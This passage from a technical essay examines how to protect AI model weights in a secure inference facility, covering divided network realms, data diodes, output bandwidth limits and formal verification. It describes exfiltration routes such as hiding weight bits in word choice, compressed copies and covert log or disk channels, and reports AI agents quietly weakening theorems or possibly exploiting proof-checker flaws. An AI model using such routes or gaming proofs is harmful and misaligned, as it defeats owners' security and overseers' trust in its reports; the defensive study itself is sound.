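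An ordinary AI data center has divisions too. NIST describes four zones, for outside access, computing, data storage and management. But administrators use the management zone to configure the computers, storage and networks, so an intruder there may be able to reach everything else. To keep the weights safe, the owner depends on the gateway that receives requests, the operating systems, the chip drivers, the storage service, the firmware and the administrators' accounts. The Linux kernel, the core of most of these operating systems, alone has tens of millions of lines of code.

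In a shared cloud, the owner also depends on the software that keeps customers apart. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can "simply rent the server next door."

This table compares a typical cloud service with the six illustrative realms, assuming that an attacker has taken over one component.

| Component under the attacker's control | Cloud service: can the weights leak? | Divided facility: can the weights leak? | Divided facility: can the attacker change answers? |
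|---|---|---|---|
| Software that receives requests | Often, by moving further in | Not from there | Only by changing the question, which the fingerprint reveals |
| AI chips, drivers or inference program | Yes | Only at the rate the boundary devices allow | Yes |
| Management system | Yes | Not directly, since it has no live connection inward | Possibly, through doctored parts or software |
| Logging system | Often, if it has broad access | Not from there | No |
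| Output gate | Usually has no equivalent | Yes, if the computation realm is also compromised | Yes |

The division protects much better against theft than against tampering. An attacker who controls the computation realm still needs a way past the boundary devices to steal the weights electronically, but can change an answer without one, and the output gate would not detect the change. RAND promises integrity as well as confidentiality, so its design presumably has some further protection against tampering. It might, for example, process each request on two separate sets of machines and compare the results, which would expose a faulty chip or one compromised set, but not a flaw that both sets share.

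A smaller trusted computing base also makes the owner more dependent on people. A custodian can carry a terabyte of data out of the building in a pocket, and the output gate cannot prevent this.

### How separate realms become connected again

The separation is most likely to fail through a service that several realms share for convenience. If intake and computation set their clocks from the same time server, an intruder may be able to move from one to the other through it. Shared backup systems and password directories create similar links, and even shared storage space can be enough. Rushby and Randell described a malicious program that signals secrets by changing how much disk space is free. An accomplice using the same disk can read the message without opening any protected files.

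Some parts of a facility need services from one another. Rushby acknowledged this, but replied that undivided systems contain the same dependencies in a less visible form. With separate machines, engineers can list each service and decide whether to duplicate it or put a check on the connection. Clocks, for example, are cheap enough that every realm can have its own.

A forgotten shared service may go unnoticed while the facility runs, so engineers have to look for it. During construction they can turn off one machine at a time and watch what stops working. If two realms fail together, they share something that may not be on the drawings. Engineers also have to trace every cable by hand, because an unused connection would not show up in that test.

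Maintenance equipment can reconnect realms in the same way. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, update its firmware and change how it starts up. The controller works independently of the operating system, and NIST lists known weaknesses, including ones that allow full remote access. A management network that joined all the controllers would link every realm in the facility, even if the main network kept them separate.

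In the illustrative division, the controllers have no network connection. The computation realm sends short fault codes out to maintenance, and technicians replace broken parts by hand. The remaining danger is that a technician plugs in a laptop to diagnose a difficult fault. An unexplained restart or a broken seal might reveal this, but the operating system's records might not, because the controller runs beneath the operating system. To find altered firmware, technicians would have to read it with a separate device and compare it with a reference copy.

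Security teams want detailed logs, but the detail can expose secrets. NIST says data centers are often required to record both users' requests and the model's answers. In an SIDC, such a record would be a second copy of the agency's secrets, stored where auditors and investigators need access. To check whether text is getting into the logs, the operator can send a request containing an invented phrase and search every log for it.

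An intruder could also send data out of the computation realm through the line that carries log entries. Keeping the entries short and in a fixed format limits how much data could leave this way. If the facility sends 3,300 answers a day and records four 16-byte entries for each, it produces about 211,000 bytes of log data a day. With a hardware limit of 250,000 bytes a day, even an intruder who controlled every bit would need almost 11,000 years to send out a terabyte of weights.

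The drawback is that investigators would know when a user sent a request and how long it was, but not its content. If an agency needs the text to catch its own staff misusing the model, it could record it on its side of the boundary, where the requests start and the answers arrive.

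## Moving data through one-way links

The one-way lines in the six-realm illustration would need data diodes, the same devices that RAND chose for its SIDC design.

### How a diode works

An ordinary fiber-optic link has two glass strands. At each end, a laser sends light down one strand and a detector receives light from the other. A diode has a single strand, with a laser at the sending end and a detector at the receiving end. The detector cannot emit a signal and the sending end has no detector to receive one, so data cannot flow backward, no matter what software an attacker has installed on either side.

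Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a diode for about $70, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. Theirs uses two media converters, small boxes that join copper network cable to fiber. The sending converter would not transmit unless it detected incoming light, so they split its outgoing beam and fed part of it back. They left the receiving converter's laser unconnected and covered it with electrical tape. This is good enough for experiments, but the owner of an SIDC would want a receiver with no laser at all, because someone could reconnect this one.

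A firewall rule can look similar to a diode but gives a weaker guarantee. A typical rule lets computers inside a network open connections to the outside and blocks connections coming the other way. Once a connection is open, data flows in both directions, because the rule only governs who may start it. A firewall also runs software, and as Story and den Besten point out, an attacker who finds a flaw in it could change the rules. The attacker would have to alter the hardware to reverse a diode.

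Some products sold as one-way may depend on software too. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose an AI terminal that only receives data, and a provisional patent application covers parts of their design. They distinguish receivers with no transmitting circuit from ordinary network connections with outbound traffic switched off, which stay one-way only while their software works correctly.

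### Sending data without a reply

Most network software needs replies. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, starts with a handshake in which the two computers exchange short messages. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender retransmits anything unacknowledged. Across a diode, the handshake never finishes, so the sender never starts sending data. Looking up the receiver's hardware address also requires a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand.

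Engineers solve this with a pair of proxies, which are programs that stand in for the computers at each end. The proxy on the sending side completes the handshake and acknowledges the data as if it were the destination. It then repackages the data for the diode, and the proxy on the far side opens a new connection to the real destination. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes this arrangement for power grid control systems. But an acknowledgement now shows only that the data reached the first proxy. If the data is lost after that, the sending program will still record a successful delivery.

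The proxies also improve security. An attack that exploits the details of a network connection should stop at the first proxy, because the proxy passes on only the content of the message. In its June rules, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires a "protocol break" of this kind at each network layer in systems that connect Secret or Top Secret networks to others.

Since the receiver cannot request a missing packet, the sender has to include extra data in advance. The simplest way is to send everything twice, but error-correcting codes can protect against loss with less extra data. For example, the sender can transmit packets A and B, then a third packet that records whether the bits in A and B differ at each position. If any one of the three goes missing, the receiver can reconstruct it from the other two. This adds 50% to the traffic, compared with 100% for sending everything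 twice, and codes that cover larger blocks can add much less.

Story and den Besten sent a billion bits at a time through their diode, thousands of times. On Linux computers, 99.99% of the losses happened because the receiving program collected packets too slowly. Netcat, a common tool with no protection against loss, completed only 93.89% of its transfers. Their own short program, limited to 500 megabits per second (Mbit/s), completed all 10,000 without any error correction. Packets tended to disappear in clusters, so a duplicate sent right after the original might disappear with it. Their finished program, pydiode, therefore sends 100 packets and then repeats the group. At the end, it sends a fingerprint of the data so the receiver can detect a failed transfer.

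About one packet in 50 million was lost without a clear cause, a small share of all losses. At that rate, a facility sending 3,300 answers a day in three packets each would lose a packet about once in 14 years. A terabyte of weights fills about 680 million standard packets, so each transfer from weight storage to the computation realm would lose around 14, and a single loss is enough to make the fingerprint check fail. The weights therefore need error correction, while for answers, sending each one twice is probably enough. Transferring the weights would also take more than two hours through a cheap diode, which carries 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s). Reloading them in under two minutes would require about 80 times that capacity.

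The main inconvenience for users is that when no answer arrives, they cannot tell whether the request got lost, failed a check at intake, or produced an answer that got lost on the way out. The terminal can only wait and send the request again.

### Two opposed diodes still make a loop

An inference facility has to let requests in and answers out. Even with a diode in each direction, information can travel in a circle, because a user can read an answer and write the next request in response. An intruder who had planted malicious code in the computation realm and taken over a user's terminal could hide commands in requests and collect the results from answers.

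The strongest guarantees hold only where data flows one way. Story and den Besten cite two classic models of computer security. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a system that no information can leave will keep its secrets even after an attacker takes it over. An intelligence agency gets this guarantee when it imports documents into a classified network and exports nothing. Under the Biba model, a system that accepts nothing from less trusted systems cannot be corrupted by them, which protects a power plant that sends out readings and accepts nothing back. An inference facility as a whole gets neither guarantee, because data must flow both in and out of it.

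Individual links can still provide these guarantees. The Biba guarantee, for example, protects the master copy of the weights from an intruder in the computation realm. Diodes are therefore more useful inside a divided facility than around an undivided one.

At the outer boundary, the gains are smaller but still useful. An intruder cannot open an interactive session, which rules out logging in remotely or sending a machine thousands of probes and watching how it reacts. The intruder has to fit every command inside a permitted request and get every result out inside a permitted answer. The Australian rules and GCSB's *Diodes*, a chapter of the security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, both justify diodes by saying that an attacker can't easily use one path both to break in and to carry data out. Both claim only that this makes an attack more difficult.

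Separate paths also let engineers check each flow independently, as the Australian Signals Directorate requires, so a flaw in the device that inspects requests does not also let data out. The two paths can run at very different speeds, with long documents arriving at hundreds of megabits per second and answers leaving at a few kilobits per second. If an answer looks suspicious, the operator can shut off the outbound path and leave everything else running.

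A permitted answer can still carry hidden data. A compromised server could write "big" to signal a 0 and "large" to signal a 1, and the sentence would read normally either way. Because of this practice, called steganography, the output gate also limits the total amount of data that leaves.

### How long it takes to copy a model out

That limit has to come from separate hardware that restricts the speed of the link, because a diode controls only the direction of data. The $70 device, if pointed outward, could carry a terabyte of weights out of the building in a little over two hours.

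The illustrative table below assumes a model with one trillion weights of one byte each, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and an intruder who can fill the entire outbound link with stolen data. The time needed to steal the weights is the number of bits divided by the link's speed.

| Outbound limit | Full copy | Copy 1/8 the size | Copy 1/50 the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s, a fast network link | 13 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
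| 16 Mbit/s, a thousand text streams | 6 days | 17 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 16 kbit/s, one text stream | 16 years | 2 years | 4 months |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 3 years | 6 months |
| 10 megabytes a day, the output gate's limit | 274 years | 34 years | 5.5 years |

Each text stream in the table runs at 1,000 tokens a second. Each token takes 16 bits, which is enough to pick one from a vocabulary of 65,536.

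The smaller copies assume the weights have been compressed. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could shrink a model's weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability. Those ratios are for two-byte weights, and the equivalent for one-byte weights is about 8 to 50 times. The upper end is less certain because it is based partly on larger models that they did not fully evaluate.

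A moderate limit on bandwidth offers much less protection if a thief can compress the model. Over a 1 Mbit/s link, which is slow by modern standards, stealing a full copy would take three months, but stealing the smallest compressed copy would take only two days. At 10 megabytes a day, stealing that smallest copy would take five and a half years, by which time the model would probably have lost most of its value.

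The limit also has to leave room for legitimate answers, so a busy facility is much harder to protect. A public chatbot serving 100,000 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each, needs an outbound link of 80 Mbit/s, and an attacker could send the full model through that in 28 hours. An agency with a few hundred analysts could manage with a limit thousands of times lower. In the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues treat a hardware limit on outbound data as the last defense if every other measure fails, but say it works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

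These times assume the worst case for the defender. Users would notice if stolen data replaced every answer, so an intruder who wants to stay hidden can use only a fraction of the capacity. The answers also have to reach the attacker. With a public chatbot, the attacker could receive them by opening an account, but at an SIDC the attacker would first have to compromise a vetted user's terminal or the output release realm.

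Slow theft also gives the owner more time to notice. Brown and colleagues' model of an attack on a public service assumes that the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting it on any given day. On that assumption, a 93-day theft has a 91% chance of going unnoticed, while a 25-year theft has about a 0.01% chance. The daily figure is a guess, but even poor monitoring becomes effective against a theft that lasts decades.

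Half of a model's weights do not make a model that works half as well, and Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is far less valuable than a complete one. An owner who discovers the theft halfway through may therefore still prevent most of the damage. If the owner also installs a new model every six months and erases the old one, the intruder has only six months to copy each version. However, if the new version differs only slightly from the old one, the weights already stolen would keep more of their value.

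Partial theft is more serious when the thief already has the rest. An agency might adapt a published model using secret documents, and the adaptation can be a small add-on to the original weights. If the add-on were 1% of a terabyte, stealing it through the output gate would take less than three years, instead of the 274 years needed for a full terabyte.

The owner can choose a limit by working backward from how long the weights need protection. To protect the illustrative model for five years, the limit can be about 6,300 bits per second if a thief can compress the model to an eighth of its size, but only about 1,000 if the thief can compress it to a fiftieth. Since compression methods keep improving, the lower figure is safer for hardware that will be in place for years.

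### Sending less and checking more

One way to stay within a low limit is to send shorter messages. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping "thinking tokens," the working text that many models generate before their final answer, inside the protected area.

The owner can also compress the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to predict each token of real chatbot conversations, so that only the tokens it predicted poorly took up much space. The compressed text took up 18% of the space needed to store each token in about 15 bits. With the same method, a 500-word answer would shrink from 24,000 bits of plain text to about 1,700. The output gate could send it in about 2 seconds instead of 26, or roughly 47,000 such answers a day instead of 3,300.

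To compress answers with a language model, the output release realm would have to run the model, though engineers want as little code there as possible. The analyst's terminal would need an identical model. If the two calculated even slightly different probabilities, the terminal might be unable to decode the answer. Ordinary compression programs shrink the data less but are far simpler.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a much more extreme version, in which the powerful model sends only yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model outside. Ten answers, totaling ten bits, fixed between 23% and 72% of the weaker model's failures on easier sets of problems and between 7% and 38% on harder ones, counting only problems that a stronger model could solve. These results overstate the method's value, because the powerful model had the correct solution available while it answered.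 Also, on a set of school mathematics problems, the weaker model fixed 19% of its failures by answering its own questions, compared with 23% when the powerful model answered them. The method is not yet ready to replace a facility's normal output, especially for work such as translation or analysis, which the experiments did not cover.

Checking the answers for hidden data looks more promising. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one using a random number. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the random numbers come from a known starting value, so a second set of machines can repeat the calculation and check whether an uncompromised server would have picked each token. A server that writes "large" where it should have written "big" produces a mismatch. Chips don't always round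 numbers the same way, so a few tokens remain uncertain and an intruder can still hide data in those.

In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this check cut the data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%, with false alarms below 1%. For a facility that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the time needed to leak a one-terabyte model would rise from about a day to more than 200 days. For the thousand text streams in the table, it would rise from six days to about three years, but the smallest compressed copy could still leak in only 23 days. The check therefore works best alongside a low limit and cannot replace it.

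It would also expose answers that an intruder had changed, but it would not expose altered weights if both sets of machines had loaded them. In the six-realm illustration, the checking machines would need a seventh realm because they have to hold the weights. They could take requests straight from intake and send the output gate a single yes or no for each answer. The extra hardware would not have to double the cost of the facility, because a model can typically process finished text three to ten times faster than it can generate new text.

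### How one-way links fail

A diode that points inward doesn't filter the data it lets in. Srinivasan and Vasu list several attacks that would still work on their receive-only terminal, including messages that exploit flaws in the software that unpacks them and small files that expand until they fill the memory. They propose checking the sender's digital signature before any other software processes the message. This blocks messages from anyone without the signing key, but whoever controls the key can still send anything. At an SIDC, an intruder on an analyst's terminal could sign malicious requests, so the facility still needs its strict limits on the length and characters of incoming requests.

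A second connection can remove all of a diode's protection. In Story and den Besten's experiment, an ordinary network cable also connected the computers so that the sender could control the receiver and collect results automatically. This was harmless in a laboratory, but a technician in a working facility might add the same kind of cable to make maintenance easier, and data could then flow backward even though the diode still worked. The Australian rules require administrators to manage gateways over a secure path isolated from all the networks the gateways connect. Radio emissions and power lines can also carry signals past a diode, and stopping them requires physical protection.

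It is safer to run the sender slowly enough that the receiver never falls behind than to add a small return line for the receiver to signal when it is ready for more data. Even if the line carried only an on or off signal, malicious code on the receiving side could leak data by switching it in a pattern. At 1,000 changes a second, it would leak about as much as the output gate's entire allowance.

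Output limits can fail through careless design even when the hardware works. Limiting each server separately does not protect the facility, because an intruder could leak a different piece of the weights from each of thousands of servers, as Rinberg and colleagues note. The limit has to cover the combined output of every outbound path, including logs and fault codes. It also has to count bits, because a limit of 3,000 answers a day does little to restrict how much data leaves if an answer can be any length.

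Choosing between limiting a link's speed and limiting its daily total is harder. A link that physically cannot exceed 930 bits per second needs no counter, but every answer is slow. A 1 Mbit/s link with a counter that cuts it off after 10 megabytes a day would deliver a 500-word answer almost instantly, which would suit an emergency command center. But if an attacker found a way to reset the counter, the time needed to steal a full copy would fall from 274 years to 93 days. The owner could reduce that risk by choosing a link only somewhat faster than the average traffic, or by having engineers prove the counter correct.

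### Diodes in government use

Governments have long used diodes. According to Story and den Besten, military and intelligence agencies use them between networks of different classification, and US nuclear regulations mention them frequently. Elsewhere, diodes are less common than other security technologies. An industry report that Story and den Besten cite attributes this to diodes' reputation for being complex and expensive.

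Governments usually build diodes into larger cross-domain systems, which also include guards, programs that check each message against a security policy. The output gate is a simple guard. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers of cross-domain systems, unlike makers of ordinary commercial gateways, plan for national security threats. It also warns that installing the right controls is not enough to make such a system safe to operate.

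Diodes on more sensitive networks need stricter security evaluation. GCSB accepts a diode with a fairly basic evaluation on Restricted networks, but requires a "high assurance" diode on networks classified Confidential or above. It also advises agencies to monitor the volume of data crossing each diode, since a sudden change may indicate an attack. Australia requires high-assurance evaluation for diodes on Secret and Top Secret networks. Australian operators must also test gateways at least every six months and compare a sample of logged events with the transfer policy at least every three months.

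This experience only partly applies to an SIDC. Many deployed diodes protect a flow that really does go one way, so they have guarantees that an inference facility as a whole cannot have. Cross-domain systems that transfer data both ways also exist, but they typically protect documents, where one leaked page can do serious harm, so their guards have to inspect content. An SIDC can protect its weights just by limiting the volume of outgoing data, which is much easier for a machine. But it must also inspect content if the agency's requests and answers are to stay secret.

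There is also less public evidence than the long record suggests. Daughety and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US Air Force, complain that outsiders cannot check the specifications or evaluation results of existing cross-domain systems. They add that the trusted components of systems at the time had no formal proofs, and cite criticism that official evaluations tend to test a product's paperwork more than the product. Government rules therefore show which diodes agencies will rely on, but give outsiders little basis for estimating how often the systems around them fail. RAND's plan to formally verify the cross-realm protocols would supply some of the missing evidence if outsiders can examine the proofs.

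## Proving that critical components behave as specified

Testing an output gate with a million messages would leave almost all of its possible inputs unchecked. There are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 3,000 bytes, and an attacker needs only one that the gate handles wrongly. Formal methods let engineers reason about all of these messages together. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, defines formal methods as "mathematically rigorous techniques for producing software and machine-checked evidence" that systems will act as intended, in a guide that SRI International (2025) quotes. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls them the gold standard for high assurance.

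RAND plans to use formal methods for the cross-realm protocols and for what it calls high-assurance components. These are separate tasks, because proving that a protocol's rules are sound does not prove that the device at the boundary follows them.

### Specification, model checking and proof

A specification states exactly what a component must and must not do, such as "The gate releases at most one message per request, and every message is exactly 3,000 bytes long." A requirement like "The gate must not leak" is too vague to check.

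In model checking, a program searches every state a design can reach for one that breaks the specification. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there, which helps engineers fix the design. The method suits small control circuits, but each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. A device with 300 bits of memory could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers can group similar states together, but large programs usually still have too many to check.

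A machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many states. A person or an AI system writes an argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that the checker is a small program that people have verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to pass.

Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a failed test shows a bug exists, and anyone can rerun the test to check. A proof makes a much stronger claim because it covers all cases, but a mistake in the definitions behind it can invalidate the whole result.

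In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for two computers to confirm each other's identity. Other researchers later produced a formal argument that it worked, but they assumed that all the participants were honest. In 1995, Gavin Lowe found an attack in which one legitimate participant impersonates another. An intruder may control a whole realm of an SIDC, so any proof about a cross-realm protocol has to account for any message a compromised realm could send.

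### Noninterference

Designers also need an exact definition of a leak. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed the standard one, noninterference, in 1982. It requires that what an outside observer can see does not depend on the protected data.

Let *w* be the protected data, *x* the requests that users send, and *O*(*w*, *x*) everything the observer sees. The system has noninterference if

*O*(*w*₁, *x*) = *O*(*w*₂, *x*)

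for all requests *x* and for every pair of possible secrets *w*₁ and *w*₂. An observer who would see the same thing with either secret in place cannot learn which one the system holds. Because the definition compares two runs, engineers cannot judge a system by looking at one run alone. A harmless-looking message is a leak if a different secret would have produced a different message.

An inference service cannot have this property if *w* is the model's weights and the observer is a user, because the model's answers must depend on its weights to be useful. For example, a model that translates a sentence correctly would produce nonsense if its weights were random. Every useful answer therefore reveals a little about the weights.

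Strict noninterference is still possible for other data in the facility. With the weights held constant, one analyst's answers should not depend on what another analyst asked. Log entries should not depend on the text of a request, apart from its length. The integrity version of noninterference requires that untrusted activity not affect protected data, as with the Biba guarantee for the master copy of the weights.

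A designer could try to prove that users learn nothing about the weights beyond what the correct answers reveal. If *F*(*w*, *x*) is the answer the model should give with weights *w* and input *x*, then whenever *F*(*w*₁, *x*) = *F*(*w*₂, *x*), users must see the same thing whether the weights are *w*₁ or *w*₂. This would rule out leaking weights disguised as text. But the proof would have to cover everything that computes the answers, including the AI chips and their drivers, which is far beyond what anybody has verified.

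A limit on how much information leaks is much easier to prove. If an observer can see at most *N* different outcomes for a given set of requests, they learn at most log₂ *N* bits about the weights. This holds even if an intruder fully controls the inference server, because the argument depends only on the device that the messages pass through.

### A gate small enough to prove

The following gate is an invented example, not part of RAND's design. It releases at most one answer per request, and every answer is a record of exactly 3,000 bytes, padded with spaces if the text is shorter. For each request it accepts, the intake realm sends the gate a "ticket" signal over a separate one-way line. The computation realm cannot send tickets.

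The gate is either idle or waiting for an answer. In the proof, *r* is the number of tickets the gate has accepted, *a* is the number of answers it has released, and *w* now stands for 1 if the gate is waiting and 0 if it is idle.

| State | Event | What the gate does | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | A ticket arrives | Starts waiting | *r* and *w* rise by 1 |
| Idle | A message arrives | Discards it | None |
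| Waiting | Another ticket arrives | Ignores it | None |
| Waiting | A message arrives in the right format | Releases it and becomes idle | *a* rises by 1, *w* falls by 1 |
| Waiting | A message arrives in any other format | Discards it and becomes idle | *w* falls by 1 |
| Waiting | Ten minutes pass | Becomes idle | *w* falls by 1 |

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that no event can make false. Here it is

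*a* + *w* ≤ *r*.

When the gate is switched on, all three numbers are 0, so the invariant holds. When the idle gate accepts a ticket, both sides rise by 1. When it releases an answer, *a* rises and *w* falls, which leaves the left side unchanged. A badly formatted message or a timeout lowers the left side, and the remaining events change nothing. The invariant therefore holds after any sequence of events. Since *w* is never negative, *a* can never exceed *r*, so the gate never releases more answers than there were requests.

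The limit on leaks comes from counting the possible outcomes. Each request produces one of at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ records or no answer, so an observer who sees only the records can learn only slightly more than 24,000 bits per request. At 3,300 requests a day, that comes to about 9.9 megabytes, just within the 10-megabyte allowance from the earlier examples.

A model checker could handle part of this too. If the gate also counts the day's answers and stops at 3,300, its control logic has only 2 × 3,301 = 6,602 states, which a computer can check instantly. But *r* and *a* can grow without limit, so an exhaustive search over them would never finish, and the proof needs the argument from the invariant.

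Finding the right invariant is often harder than checking it. The tools for Dafny, a programming language, fill in much of a proof automatically. But according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users still often have to supply the invariants themselves, which takes knowledge most developers lack. Dafny's developers proposed a tool that uses a language model to suggest invariants.

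The proof leaves a good deal open:

- An intruder can still fill the permitted records with pieces of the weights.
- Someone may receive another person's answer. Suppose the model takes 11 minutes over one analyst's request. By then the gate has timed out and may have accepted a ticket for a second analyst, in which case it releases the first analyst's answer as the reply to the second. The invariant still holds. Matching request numbers would prevent the accident, though an intruder on the server could write a false number.
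- An intruder who controls the intake realm can send false tickets, which is why the gate needs its own daily limit.
- The moment at which an answer leaves can carry information, and the proof counts only the contents of the records.
- A gate that never releases anything satisfies the invariant perfectly. Engineers have to prove separately that valid answers get through.
- The circuit may differ from the design, or another cable may bypass the gate.

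### What engineers have proved, and at what cost

The best-known result concerns seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating system core that keeps programs apart) with about 8,700 lines of C code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a machine-checked proof shows the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. Dafny gives a ratio of 8 to 1 for CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness.

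At seL4's rate, one person verifies about 435 lines of code a year. The control program for an output gate might have 500 lines, which would take one person a little over a year. A Linux kernel with 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years at the same rate, and the true figure would be higher because verification gets harder as programs grow. This is a strong reason for a designer who wants proofs to put the security functions in tiny separate devices.

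In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel, when suitably configured, prevents isolated programs from passing information to each other, a form of noninterference. The proof does not cover information passed through timing. A designer could use seL4 to run two jobs on one boundary computer, but using separate computers would avoid the timing problem.

Researchers have also verified hardware. In a design called Sequestered Encryption, secret data stays encrypted in memory and in most of the processor. A small hardware unit decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result. No software runs inside the unit, so a malicious program handles only encrypted values. In 2023, Qinhan Tan and colleagues verified that the design does not reveal secret data, directly or through digital side channels such as timing, whatever program it runs.

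This approach is attractive for the computation realm, where the software is too large to trust. If software could never read the weights, an attacker could not copy them just by taking over the inference program. But decrypting data before each calculation and encrypting the result afterward takes time and circuitry, and a frontier model needs trillions of calculations for each answer. An AI chip built this way would be a major new product, so the approach does not fit RAND's aim of building an SIDC with existing technology.

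### Proofs written by AI

AI has sharply reduced the labor that proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find crashes. They converted each test into a claim that no input up to a fixed size could cause a memory error, which Claude then had to prove.

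Claude has written 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that the proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. When a proof failed because of a real bug, Claude wrote a fix. It found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML.

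Attackers commonly exploit memory errors to take control of a computer with a malformed message, so this kind of proof would be valuable for the software that receives requests in an SIDC. The size limit would hardly matter, since the intake program would reject anything close to 64 megabytes. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. This is acceptable for a simple intake program but not for an inference server, which does thousands of things at once. A program without memory errors can still send an answer to the wrong person, so for a stronger guarantee, engineers have to prove that the code follows a full specification. According to OpenNET, Claude did this for the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format.

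Engineers who verify compiled code do not have to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Anthropic's proofs were for RISC-V chips, which have a fairly simple instruction set. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof for x86, the more complicated instruction set that most servers use. It covers a Linux program from start to finish, including the standard C library built into it. Keles considers this only a small part of the problem, because engineers still have to trust mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

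The RAND center that produced the SIDC report also conceived and funded HighVoltage, a verification trial described in Galois' *High Voltage*. Galois and Math, Inc. are using different proof tools to try to verify part of WireGuard, software in the Linux kernel that encrypts traffic between computers. Each team is working on the roughly 1,200 lines of code that set up a connection. They want to show that the code is free of memory errors and follows the protocol, which are the two uses RAND has in mind for proofs in an SIDC. At the rate seL4 was verified, the work would take nearly three person-years, but the teams hope to finish in days or weeks. If they fail, they will publish an account of what stopped them.

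Verifying the inference software itself is more ambitious. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project that aims to build language model inference software with machine-checked guarantees. The failures it addresses include ones that would let one customer's queries affect another's on the same chip. The UK research agency ARIA funds Keystone, which has only recently started. Even if it succeeds, the owner of an SIDC would still have to trust the chips, their firmware and probably their drivers.

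The motto is mostly right about the proofs. If Claude makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and Claude tries again. This also protects against an attacker who has tampered with the AI, unless the checker has a flaw. Keles reports that when people discuss new proofs in Lean, a popular proof language, they now consider whether an AI exploited such a flaw. The owner of an SIDC could guard against this by running the proofs through a second checker written by a different team.

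### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Trust in AI matters much more when the AI also writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus point out that no proof checker can verify whether the mathematical model matches the real code or whether the specification matches what people want.

The SysMoBench benchmark tests whether specifications written by AI models match the code they describe. When researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models, the specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

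They illustrate the second question with a deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5. An AI system translated the statement into Lean but made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original.

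The same mistake could make a proof about an output gate worthless. If the theorem assumed something no real message could satisfy, the checker would accept the proof even though the gate could release anything. Reviewers can look for this by running the gate on a few ordinary messages and confirming that the messages meet the theorem's assumptions. They can also remove the length check and confirm that the proof fails.

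*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that the AI agents in its case studies were good at completing individual proofs but unreliable at designing the overall structure. They sometimes weakened a theorem or changed its meaning without flagging the change. Results improved most when experts set the definitions and assumptions beforehand. An SIDC's designers would have to do this for every boundary device, which is manageable if each device has a page of rules. Most existing software has no such page, which is the complaint behind Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*.

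Mathematicians have an advantage here because they often agree in advance on the statement to be proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a machine-checked proof of the theorem in just under two weeks. A separate program confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Lean's standard mathematics library. No standard library specifies what an output gate should do, so people would have to write and review that specification.

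### Hardware and timing outside the proof

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* acknowledges that verification greatly reduces the number of things people have to trust, but that they always have to trust something, such as the hardware or the physical environment. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. A proof that software doesn't leak secrets would not have revealed the flaw, because such proofs assume that the processor enforces its own access rules.

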